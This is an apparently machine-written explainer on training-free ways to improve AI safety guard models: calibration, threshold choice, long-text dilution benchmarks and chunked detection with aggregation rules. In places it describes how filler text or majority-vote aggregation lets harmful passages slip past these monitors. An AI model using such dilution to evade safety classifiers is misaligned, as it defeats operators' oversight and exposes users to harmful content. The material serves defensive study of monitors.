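# Improving AI safety classifiers at inference time without retraining

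## What a guard model does and what can be changed without retraining

A guard model is a classifier that labels the text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe. Most guard models are language models fine-tuned for this one task, and companies run them alongside chatbots and agents as a separate safety layer. Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are two well-known families.

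Guard models often miss a harmful passage in a long text, and many give scores that overstate how often they are right. An operator can address these problems with further training or with a training-free method, which leaves the weights alone and changes how the operator uses the model at inference time, when it runs on actual traffic. For example, the operator might cut a long text into pieces and check each one, or move the score at which a text counts as unsafe. The possible changes depend on what the guard model exposes and what data the operator has.

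### Before the main model, after it, or both

A guard model can check the user's prompt before it reaches the main model, or check the main model's response before it reaches the user. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls these tasks prompt classification and response classification. The guard model receives only the prompt for prompt classification, but both the prompt and the response for response classification.

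Checking the prompt and checking the response catch different failures. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm ran with NVIDIA, gives reasons for both checks. A prompt check can stop a jailbreak attempt (a prompt written to get around the main model's safety training) before the main model runs, which saves the cost of running it. A response check is needed when an innocent-looking request produces a harmful answer. Some products use only one check, and some guard models can judge the prompt and the response in one call.

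When the guard model flags a response, the system typically replaces it with a fixed refusal. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) treats the main model and the guard model as one system and points out that every answer takes a full pass through both. Checking responses can also add a delay, because the system may have to hold the text back until the check is finished. Streaming guard models avoid this by checking the text while the main model is still generating it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for instance, trains its guard model on a label for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the label switches to unsafe at the first harmful token.

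### From text to verdict

A guard model that judges a finished text takes an instruction as input. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the instruction contains a task definition, the safety policy with its harm categories, the conversation to judge and the required output format. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard lists 23 categories, from violence to "Immoral/Unethical".

Because the categories are in the prompt, an operator can often change them without changing the weights. *Llama Guard* (2023) tested this. With the categories of OpenAI's moderation dataset in its instruction, and no training examples from that dataset, Llama Guard scored 0.847 on it (1 is perfect), against 0.856 for OpenAI's own moderation service. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a newer guard model with 3 billion parameters whose input has three fields: an instruction that sets the context and strictness,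 one yes/no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the document itself. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* explains that the operator writes the policy as a plain-language question, so a new policy needs no new training.

The verdict comes from the first token of the model's answer. A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number, the logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. For a guard model only the label tokens matter. Write $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$ for their logits. The harm score is the softmax over these two tokens:

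$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

The second form shows that the score depends only on the difference between the two logits, called the logit margin. A margin of zero gives a score of 0.5.

Suppose a guard model reads a text and gives "unsafe" a logit of 2.1 and "safe" a logit of 2.5. The margin is −0.4, and the harm score is 8.17 / (8.17 + 12.18), or about 0.40. The operator compares this score with a threshold. The text passes at the common threshold of 0.5, but the model flags it at 0.35 with the same weights.

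The score depends on the label tokens, which differ between guard models. Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe", while other models output "yes" or "no" to a question about harm. One label can also have several spellings, so *Granite Guardian* (2024) adds up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" and "No" among the most likely tokens. The formula ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so the score can be the same whether the two labels together hold 98% of the probability or 2%. At 2%, the model was about to output something other than a label, and the score means little. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses the two-token score but also keeps the total probability of both labels as a check.

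### Measuring the errors

Take 1,000 texts, of which 100 are truly unsafe, and suppose a guard model produces these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Unsafe recall is the share of truly unsafe texts that the guard model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of truly safe texts that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. Some papers give the complement of this figure, here 95%, and call it safe recall or specificity. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are truly unsafe: 80 of 125, or 64%. Unsafe F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

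$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} \approx 0.71$$

Most papers lead with F1, but F1 scores from datasets with different shares of unsafe text are not comparable. If the same guard model gets 500 unsafe and 500 safe texts, and its recall stays at 80% and its false positive rate at 5%, its precision rises to 94% and its F1 to 0.86, although the model has not improved. The unsafe share can be far below half, as in ToxicChat, a common test set of real user prompts, where only about 7% of prompts are toxic.

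An operator can usually set a guard model to miss fewer unsafe texts by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for borderline content, which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested both modes of the 8-billion-parameter version on texts of about 256 words. Strict mode caught 88% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones, while loose mode caught 57% and wrongly flagged 4%.

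The better mode depends on the data. On ToxicChat prompts, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives this model an F1 of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another test set, strict mode does better, with 91.4 against 76.0. Since changing this one setting can shift F1 by about 15 points, it makes sense to try such settings before retraining. But the Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each benchmark, and an operator would need labelled examples of their own traffic to make the same choice.

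### Why an operator might not retrain

Operators often lack the labelled data needed to retrain a guard model. The Qwen Team used 1.19 million samples to train Qwen3Guard's generative version, and Shieldstral's training set has about 54.1 million. Adapting an existing guard model takes far fewer samples, but someone still has to label them. According to *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), operators tend to have occasional user complaints instead, some of which are wrong.

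In other cases the operator can't retrain the model because they don't have access to its weights. OpenAI's omni-moderation model, for example, is available only as a hosted service. The interface to a closed model may also leave out its scores. *UniGuard* (2026) reports no calibration error for proprietary models because their interfaces did not return token probabilities.

Then there is cost. Training takes computing time and staff, and the operator has to test the new version and host it.

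Retraining can also break something that worked. In *Guard Vector*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Korean guard model on complete responses and tested it on two datasets. On the first, fine-tuning raised F1 for complete responses from 91.6 to 98.8. But when the model received each response in growing pieces, as it would in a streaming system, fine-tuning lowered F1 from 92.5 to 83.6. On the second dataset, streaming F1 fell from 94.7 to 71.5. Testing only complete responses would have missed the decline in streaming performance.

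Retraining carries this risk but does not always cause the problem. When Lee and colleagues trained on partial responses instead, the model scored about 98 both ways on both datasets. *UniGuard* reports that fine-tuning a small Qwen3Guard model for new tasks did not substantially weaken its original abilities. An operator who retrains has to run such checks for every way the guard model is used. Training-free methods also need testing, but the operator can switch them off to restore the original guard model.

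### What access a method needs

At the lowest level of access, an operator sees only the guard model's verdict but can still choose which text to send, how often to send it and how to combine the answers. In chunked detection, one of the methods Chen and colleagues propose, the operator cuts a long text into segments of equal length, runs the guard model on each and flags the whole text if any segment is labelled unsafe. This works with any guard model that returns a label, though a text of 32,768 words in segments of 512 words takes 64 calls. *CorrectGuard* (2026) also works at this level of access. It trains or prompts a second model to estimate, from the input and the verdict alone, whether the verdict is correct.

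If the model returns harm scores, the operator can also move the threshold, correct scores that are systematically too high or too low, and distinguish a segment scored 0.49 from one scored 0.02, a difference that a label alone hides. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) combines the scores of segments according to how the parts of the text relate to one another. None of this is possible with a closed model that returns only a label.

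Some methods need access to the model's internal states, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Attention heads, for example, are parallel units that determine how much each token draws on the others. Chen and colleagues' second method, attention-head sharpening, changes how strongly certain heads concentrate on particular tokens. The weights stay the same, but the operator has to run the model on hardware they control and alter its computation.

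### What data a method needs

"Training-free" methods leave the model's weights unchanged, but they may still need data, and their data requirements vary a lot.

Some methods need no additional data. In contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues tested on guard models, the operator runs the model on an empty input, such as a space or "N/A", to see whether it favors "safe" or "unsafe", then corrects later scores for that bias. Zhang and Wan describe their method as working "without additional data curation or model training".

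Batch calibration estimates the lean from a batch of real texts instead. The texts don't need labels, but they have to come from the traffic the guard model will classify. Liu and colleagues used the entire test set as the batch, but a live system doesn't have that many texts when it starts running.

Many methods need labelled texts to choose a few settings. Temperature scaling, which softens or sharpens scores, has one setting, which Liu and colleagues fitted on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. A threshold is also a single number that can be chosen using labelled texts. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which covers prompts in Bangla, used 348 labelled examples to choose a threshold of 0.43 and kept 0.35 as an alternative for operators who want higher recall.

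LongGuard also belongs here. Chen and colleagues choose the settings for both their methods from a table with 16 cells, one for each combination of eight text lengths and two tasks (prompt or response). Each cell holds the settings that gave the best unsafe F1 on a large set of labelled synthetic texts (roughly 21,000, taking 70% of their 30,400). To pick the attention heads, they also need to know where the harmful passage is in each text. The labels come from 17 public benchmarks, so an operator would not have to write new ones but would need a new table for each new guard model.

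Finally, a method may look up labelled examples while it runs. *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (2026) keeps a database of known attacks and calls its updates training-free, because covering a new attack means adding an entry. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) notes that such memories are limited to attacks someone has already encountered.

| Access | No data | Unlabelled batch | Labelled set for settings | Bank of labelled examples |
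|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Chunked detection with a preset segment length | – | Chunked detection with fitted segment lengths | Rules drawn from user corrections |
| Harm scores | Contextual calibration; combining segment scores by text structure | Batch calibration | Temperature scaling; choice of threshold | – |
| Internal states | – | – | Attention-head sharpening | – |

Only the methods in the "no data" column strictly meet the condition "no new data". A method's column can depend on how it is used. Chunked detection, for example, needs no data if the operator guesses a segment length, but finding the best length for each guard model requires labels.

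LiSA and Guard Vector are borderline cases of improving a guard model without retraining. LiSA keeps the guard model frozen and turns mistakes that users report into written rules, which it adds to the model's prompt when a similar case comes up. In simulated deployments, this raised average F1 from 0.818 to 0.962, and to 0.917 when a fifth of the reports had the wrong label. LiSA is training-free in the sense used here, but it needs new labelled data. Guard Vector subtracts the weights of a base model from those of a guard model made from it, then adds the difference to a third model of the same architecture, such as one with further training in Korean. This step uses no labels or training, and it raised F1 on complete responses from 82.1 to 91.6 on one Korean dataset and from 83.3 to 94.8 on another, but it produces a guard model with new weights.

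## Why guard models miss harmful passages in long texts

Guard models often catch a harmful passage on its own but miss it inside a long harmless text. An attacker can exploit this by padding a harmful request. The problem also affects ordinary use, since users paste in whole documents and reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer. Guard-model benchmarks mostly contain short texts. In those that Chen and colleagues used for LongGuard, the prompts to be classified average between 8 and 182 words, depending on the benchmark.

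### Testing guard models on long texts

LongGuard introduces a test called SafetyNIAH (Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack), which puts a short labelled passage into a long neutral text and checks whether the guard model still gives the right verdict. The whole text counts as unsafe if the passage is unsafe.

The neutral text comes from 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, cut into chunks of up to 2,048 characters. Some articles could trigger a guard model by themselves, so Chen and colleagues ran a set of guard models over every chunk and dropped those that any of the models flagged. They then built texts of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words, and placed the harmful passage at the start, one quarter of the way through, halfway through, three quarters of the way through or at the end. The filler is random in half of the texts and on a topic close to the passage's in the other half.

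They tested 13 guard models. Two of these are versions of Qwen3Guard with a strict and a loose mode, which makes 15 configurations. Between the shortest and the longest texts, unsafe recall fell by 50 points on average. These are the figures (in %) for seven of the configurations:

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 |
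| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | 64.4 | 47.3 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

Performance on short texts is a poor predictor of performance on long ones. WildGuard and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard score within 3 points of each other at 256 words but 69 points apart at 32,768. Llama Guard 3 has already lost over 28 points by 1,024 words, which is about two pages.

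Average recall falls steadily as texts get longer, but some models recover slightly at the longest lengths. NemotronGuard V2's recall rises from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Its successor, V3, and Llama Guard 4 each gain less than 3 percentage points between the last two lengths in the table.

Safe recall rose by only 1.3 points on average across the 15 configurations in Chen and colleagues' results, although they describe the change as a fall. It rose by 3 to 17 points in 11 configurations because the guard models labelled more texts safe, including harmful ones. ShieldGemma labelled every text of 16,384 words or more as safe. Safe recall fell in the other four configurations, by as much as 32 points for NemotronGuard V3. These models often stopped answering in the required format, and the test counts unreadable answers as errors.

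The position of a harmful passage matters more as texts get longer. In prompts, guard models caught harmful passages more often at the very start or end than in between, and this gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. At 32,768 words, recall at the end dropped from 55% to 31%, and the end lost much of its advantage. In responses, guard models did best at every length when the passage was at the start.

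The failure also occurs in other kinds of text. Chen and colleagues put 800 of the passages into chat logs, source code and Chinese Wikipedia text and retested six of the guard models. Unsafe recall fell by 41 points in chat logs, 35 in code and 33 in Chinese text.

### Dilution or length?

Adding filler makes a text longer and also dilutes the harmful passage, reducing its share of the text. A 100-word passage makes up 39% of a 256-word text but 0.3% of a 32,768-word text.

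To separate the two, Chen and colleagues built a second set of texts in which copies of the harmful passage fill the whole length. These texts are just as long, but all of their content is harmful. The averages below cover the 13 guard models, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode:

| What fills the text | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
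| Copies of the harmful passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

Greater length lowered performance by about 18 points without dilution and about 51 points with it. If the two effects add up, dilution accounts for roughly two thirds of the 51-point loss.

That split is only approximate. Repetition gives the model a chance to notice the passage at every position in the text, which could partly hide how much length hurts detection of a single passage. But a text made of 300 copies of one paragraph is also very unusual, and some of the 18 points may come from that.

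Chen and colleagues also grouped the texts with harmless filler by how much of the text the harmful passage takes up. For prompts, unsafe recall was 73.7% where the passage filled at least half of the text and 31.7% where it filled less than 0.5%. This is consistent with dilution, but length could also explain it, because the texts with the smallest shares are also the longest.

Separate evidence suggests that length does harm even without dilution. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested two general language models with up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between a problem and its question. They masked these tokens so the models could not attend to them. The input then differed from a short one only in the distance between the problem and the question. Accuracy still fell on all four tasks for both models, by 8 to 50 points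 at the longest distance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62.8% to 41.7%.

Solving a problem is a different task from flagging a passage, so these numbers don't apply directly to guard models. But they suggest that a method that only counters dilution will leave some of the loss. Chunked detection should help with both causes because it shortens the text and raises the harmful share, whereas attention-head sharpening doesn't shorten the text.

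### Context windows and training on short texts

A simpler explanation would be that the long texts don't fit in the model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can process at once. A text of 32,768 English words comes to over 40,000 tokens.

Context window limits can't explain most of the failure. Llama Guard 3 and both NemotronGuard models are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which has an advertised window of 128,000 tokens. The longest texts fit easily, yet these three models lost between 39 and 61 points. WildGuard's base model, Mistral 7B v0.3, has a window of about 32,000 tokens, so the longest texts probably exceed it. But WildGuard's recall had already fallen to 13.7% at 4,096 words, far below that limit.

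The context window may still matter for some models at the longest lengths. From 16,384 words on, ShieldGemma's unsafe recall is exactly 0% and its safe recall is 100%, which looks more like a hard limit than gradual dilution. But its unsafe recall had already dropped from 41.5% to 6.7% by 4,096 words.

A text that fits in the context window can also be much longer than any text the guard model was fine-tuned on. *AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj et al., 2025) trained a guard model on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 282 long documents, such as incident reports and multi-turn conversations. Some of these had harmful content written into them in a way that kept the text coherent. The model caught 96% of the documents with safety risks and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. When it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, it caught 78% of the documents with safety risks.

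So a guard model can do well on long texts, at least on this test. It is unclear how much the long training texts contributed, because Kasundra and colleagues did not run other guard models on the same documents or train a version on short texts only. The documents may also be easier than SafetyNIAH's.

### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues attribute dilution to attention. Just before a guard model gives its verdict, the last token of the input draws information from all earlier tokens. Each attention head gives every earlier token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Every added token therefore takes some weight away from the rest, even if its score is low.

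A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens, of which $k$ are harmful, and a head scores each harmful token higher than each harmless one by a gap $\Delta$. The total weight on the harmful passage is

$$A = \frac{k e^{\Delta}}{k e^{\Delta} + (n - k)}$$

With 100 harmful tokens and a gap of 2, the passage gets 83% of the weight in a text of 256 tokens but only 2% in a text of 32,768. Solving for the gap gives

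$$\Delta = \ln\frac{A}{1 - A} + \ln\frac{n - k}{k}$$

To keep 83% of the weight on the passage in the longer text, the gap would have to grow from 2 to about 7.3. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that the gap needed to hold a fixed share of attention grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) uses the same spreading of attention to explain why models fail to find the right document in very long inputs.

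In six guard models, Chen and colleagues measured the last token's attention to the harmful passage, averaged over all heads and layers. From the shortest to the longest texts, it fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while attention to the filler rose. The texts grew by a factor of 128, so the passage still gets more attention than it would if attention were spread evenly over the text. In the texts made of repeated passages, attention to harmful content rose.

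The logit margin followed the same pattern. With harmless filler, the average margin on unsafe texts shrank in all six models, and in several of them the margin crossed zero for many texts, changing the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". With repeated passages, the margin did not fall systematically.

The proposed explanation is that filler draws attention away from the harmful passage, which lowers the margin, which turns the verdict to "safe". Chen and colleagues tested whether attention, margin and unsafe recall are still correlated after removing the part that length explains. They calculated these partial correlations from 48 data points, one for each combination of six models and eight lengths. The partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and unsafe recall, and 0.56 between attention and unsafe recall.

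The 0.83 correlation is less informative than it looks, because the margin practically determines the verdict. The link between attention and margin is the one that needed testing, but the 48 data points come from only six models, and a model that attends more to harmful passages may also differ in other ways, such as its training data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't prove causation.

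### Showing the model only the harmful passage

Chen and colleagues ran an intervention, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They took unsafe texts of 8,192 words or more and hid everything except the harmful passage and the fixed wording of the guard model's prompt. Unsafe recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead of the passage, recall fell from 47.8% to 24.0%. Hiding text therefore helped only when the harmful passage stayed visible.

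This shows that the filler causes many of the misses, and that guard models can often classify the passage correctly without it. It doesn't show that the filler causes misses by drawing attention away from the passage, because hiding the filler would also remove any other effect it has.

Chen and colleagues also tested attention directly. They took a small set of heads that pick out harmful passages and multiplied the last token's attention to the passage by 8. Unsafe recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so attention to the passage does influence the verdict. But the gain was much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the filler. Either the chosen heads account for only part of the effect, or the filler also lowers recall in some other way.

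The six models flagged 24.0% of the texts even when the harmful passage was hidden, although guard models had already screened the filler. They may therefore have flagged some of the 47.8% they caught in the full texts for reasons other than the harmful passage. When only the passage was visible, the models still missed about 30%. They would probably miss many of these passages at any length, since they missed 21% on average at 256 words.

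### Does harmless text make everything look safe?

Filler could also cause guard models to miss harmful passages by making the whole input look harmless. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence for this from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. The researchers added five Wikipedia documents to each of 6,795 harmful questions and compared the verdicts with and without the documents. They tested three versions of Llama Guard and two general-purpose OpenAI models prompted to act as guard models.

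The documents changed 10.9% of the verdicts on prompts, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts. When the models judged responses, 8.4% of the verdicts changed.

She and her colleagues then repeated the test on 1,569 safe questions that guard models tend to flag by mistake. About 14% of the verdicts on prompts changed, but this time only a third of the changes were for the worse. In both tests, the documents made the guard models more likely to answer "safe", so they missed more harmful questions but wrongly flagged fewer safe ones. The researchers suggest that guard models may associate encyclopedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the input becomes more complex.

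Dilution could also produce this pattern, because filler would dilute a suspicious but safe passage just as it dilutes a harmful one. Varying the number of documents is a better test. If dilution were the main cause, ten documents should cause many more changes than one. But a single document caused most of the changes, and for most of the models, adding more documents caused few others. She and colleagues conclude that context length is probably not the main cause.

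However, they mainly counted changed verdicts, which can hide a shift toward worse ones. On harmful prompts, the share of Llama Guard 4's changes that were for the worse rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten. For Llama Guard 3, it rose from 50% to 75%. More filler did lead both models to miss more harmful prompts. The test inputs were also far shorter than the longest ones in SafetyNIAH. Both effects may well be real, with the mere presence of harmless text mattering most in short inputs and dilution becoming the main cause as inputs grow.

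### The same weakness in general language models

Guard models inherit some of this weakness from the language models they are built on. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) tested three general models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) without any fine-tuning for safety. They mixed harmful and harmless sentences from datasets of hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments, numbered them, and asked each model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. Most prompts were 600 to 6,000 tokens long, and harmful sentences made up between 5% and 50% of the text.

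Their results on dilution agree with LongGuard's. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they listed were harmless. Recall also fell as prompts got longer and rose with the share of harmful sentences. The models often listed about the right number of sentences but picked the wrong ones, so they could roughly estimate how much harm the text contained but not locate it.

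Studies agree only in part on how the position of harmful text affects detection. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's 1,500-token prompts, models generally did best on harmful sentences in the first third and worst on those in the last third. SafetyNIAH also shows an advantage for harmful content at the start, but in prompts its guard models did well at the end too. This difference is not surprising, because Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked models to find every harmful sentence, whereas a guard model only has to notice one.

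When the models received each sentence separately, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic comments, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. Cutting a text into very small pieces can therefore reduce missed harm but cause more false alarms.

### How far inserted passages resemble real texts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial texts, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. In these texts, a harmful passage is surrounded by unrelated material, but real harmful texts are often structured differently. The harm may build up over a conversation, or become clear only when the reader combines several parts that look innocent. SafetyNIAH does not test for such harm, and a method that restores recall on inserted passages may not help detect it.

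It is hard to say whether inserting a harmful passage into filler text makes the task easier or harder. The guard models did slightly worse when the filler was unrelated to the passage, even though an insult in the middle of an article about a cricketer stands out to a human reader. Filler on the same topic raised unsafe recall by 2 to 4 points, which Chen et al. think is because related text keeps the model sensitive to the risk. In She et al.'s tests on responses, however, documents related to the question changed slightly more verdicts than random ones in four of five models. The two results can both be right, because a changed verdict isn't always a miss.

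Safe recall would probably be lower in practice than on SafetyNIAH, because the benchmark's filler excludes every chunk that any of the screening models flagged. Real documents contain news about violence, medical details and crude jokes, so an operator should expect more false alarms on them.

The labels are debatable too. Some of the inserted passages are very short, and one is a seven-word insult to women. SafetyNIAH labels a text of 32,768 words unsafe if it contains one such sentence. That makes sense for an operator who wants to block any abusive sentence, but another might reasonably allow a long document that quotes one. A request for weapon instructions hidden in the same document would be just as harmful regardless of the length of the surrounding text.

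## Splitting a text and combining the verdicts

Splitting a long text into segments and combining the verdicts on them catches many harmful passages that a guard model misses in the full text. It also gives the model many more chances to flag harmless text by mistake, and it hides context the model may need to judge a segment.

### Chunked detection

The simplest version, Chen and colleagues' chunked detection, divides a text of $L$ words into $N = \lceil L/W \rceil$ non-overlapping segments of $W$ words and flags the text if any segment is unsafe. The only setting is the segment length, and they tried 64, 128, 256 and 512 words. Meta's small jailbreak detector, *Prompt Guard*, can read only 512 tokens at once, so its page similarly recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the segments in parallel.

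Fixed segments can cut a harmful passage in two. If a passage of $m$ words starts at a random point and is no longer than the segment length $W$, the chance of a cut is about $(m-1)/W$. For a 100-word passage, that is 19% with 512-word segments and 77% with 128-word segments. With 64-word segments, a cut is certain. The guard model may still recognise one of the pieces, so a cut doesn't always lead to a miss.

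Overlapping segments reduce this problem. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model for prompts that reads long inputs through a sliding window and flags the input if any window is unsafe. With windows of 1,024 tokens that advance by 512, every passage of up to 512 tokens lies whole in at least one window. The overlap about doubles the number of calls. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the sliding window, so it is unclear how much the overlap helps.

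*HaloGuard 2.0* uses a less compute-intensive scheme for responses longer than the 2,048 tokens its guard model was trained on. It scores one window at the start and one at the end, and takes the higher score where they overlap. This catches a harmful passage that an attacker puts before or after long filler, but neither window covers the middle of a response longer than about 4,096 tokens.

### Five aggregation rules

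Chunked detection flags a text if any segment is unsafe, but an operator who can see the harm scores can combine them using other rules. Here $s_i$ is the harm score of segment $i$ and $t$ is the threshold. The table applies five common rules, with $t = 0.5$, to a text whose eight segments score 0.05, 0.10, 0.08, 0.92, 0.06, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.07. The last column gives the results if the fourth segment scores 0.20 instead of 0.92.

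| Rule | Unsafe if | Fourth segment 0.92 | Fourth segment 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | at least one $s_i \ge t$ | 1 of 8: unsafe | 0 of 8: safe |
| Maximum | $\max_i s_i \ge t$ | 0.92: unsafe | 0.20: safe |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i \ge t$ | 0.18: safe | 0.09: safe |
| Majority | more than $N/2$ segments have $s_i \ge t$ | 1 of 8: safe | 0 of 8: safe |
| Noisy-OR | $1 - \prod_i (1 - s_i) \ge t$ | 0.95: unsafe | 0.54: unsafe |

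"Any" and "maximum" always give the same verdict when they use the same threshold. "Any" works with labels alone, while "maximum" gives the whole text a score that the operator can log or compare with a different threshold later.

Averaging the segment scores again lets harmless text dilute a harmful segment. A segment that scores 0.92 and a harmless one that scores 0.05 average less than 0.5, and every further harmless segment lowers the result. Majority voting is even worse, because an attacker only has to make sure that most of the text is harmless. Both rules make more sense for combining repeated judgements of the same text than for combining judgements of different segments.

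Some evidence for taking the maximum comes from a related task, detecting made-up statements in language models' answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways to do this using features computed for each token. Taking the maximum of each feature beat taking the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the average gains were small, at 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUC (a measure of how well a detector ranks bad answers above good ones). These maximums and means were inputs to a trained classifier, so the result supports the general idea more than any particular rule for guard models.

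Noisy-OR treats a text as unsafe if any segment is harmful. The combined score would be the probability of at least one harmful segment if the segment scores were true probabilities and the segments were independent. But small scores add up. In the last column of the table, no segment looks harmful, but noisy-OR still flags the text. If every segment of a harmless text scores 0.02, the combined score passes 0.5 at 35 segments and reaches 0.73 at 64. *Split the Labor* (2026) compares noisy-OR with adding up log-odds and counts it as an advantage of noisy-OR that each new piece of evidence adds less as the total nears 1, so volume alone never produces certainty. Volume alone can still easily push a long text over a threshold, so noisy-OR needs scores that are accurate close to zero, and guard models are rarely tuned for that.

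### How false positives build up

The "any" rule has a similar problem. Suppose a guard model wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless segments. It passes one harmless segment with probability $1-f$. If its errors on different segments are independent, it passes all $N$ segments of a harmless text with probability $(1-f)^N$. The false positive rate for whole texts is therefore

$$F = 1 - (1-f)^N$$

With $f$ at 1%, which would be very good for a single text, $F$ is 47% for 64 segments and 99% for 512. Solving for $f$ shows how accurate the guard model would have to be:

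$$f = 1 - (1-F)^{1/N}$$

To hold $F$ to 5% over 64 segments, $f$ must be about 0.08%, or one false alarm in 1,250 segments. Over 512 segments, it must be 0.01%. An operator with access to harm scores can raise the threshold to reach these rates, but the guard model will then miss more harmful segments. Checking such a low rate also takes a lot of data, since 10,000 harmless segments would produce only eight false alarms at 0.08%.

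Another option is to flag a text only when more than one segment is flagged. With $f$ at 1% and 64 independent segments, the chance of at least two false alarms is 13%, down from 47% for at least one. But a harmful passage that fits inside one segment will then usually get through. *HaloGuard 2.0* uses a compromise for token scores, flagging a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. An operator could apply the same kind of rule to segments, with thresholds fitted to their guard model.

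False alarms also inflate unsafe recall. If the guard model misses the harmful segment but wrongly flags a harmless one in the same text, the text still counts as detected. With $f$ at 1% and 64 segments, a guard model that never recognised the harmful segment would still flag about 47% of the unsafe texts. Recall figures for chunked detection therefore mean little without the false positive rate.

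### Why real segments do better than the formula

Segments of one document share a topic, vocabulary and style, so a guard model that wrongly flags one page of a toxicology textbook will probably wrongly flag others. Because these errors are positively correlated, the false alarms fall on fewer texts, and $F$ is lower than the formula predicts for the same average $f$.

As an extreme example, suppose 5% of texts are on sensitive subjects, and a guard model wrongly flags 20% of the segments in those texts but flags none in other texts. The average $f$ is still 1%, but only 5% of texts with 64 segments would contain a false alarm, instead of 47%. Whatever the correlation, $F$ can't fall below $f$ or rise above $Nf$.

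Chen and colleagues measured the false positive rate of chunked detection on SafetyNIAH, their test of short passages hidden in long filler. The figures below are averages over six guard models with 64-word segments. The last column applies the formula with an $f$ of 6.0%, the value implied by the rate for four segments.

| Number of segments | Measured false positive rate | Predicted if errors were independent |
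|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| 16 | 30.8% | 62.6% |
| 64 | 44.3% | 98.0% |
| 256 | 64.2% | over 99.9% |
| 512 | 75.5% | over 99.9% |

The measured rate grows far more slowly than the formula predicts. Between 4 and 16 segments, its growth matches an independent error rate of about 1.0% per added segment. Between 256 and 512 segments, it matches a rate of only about 0.15%.

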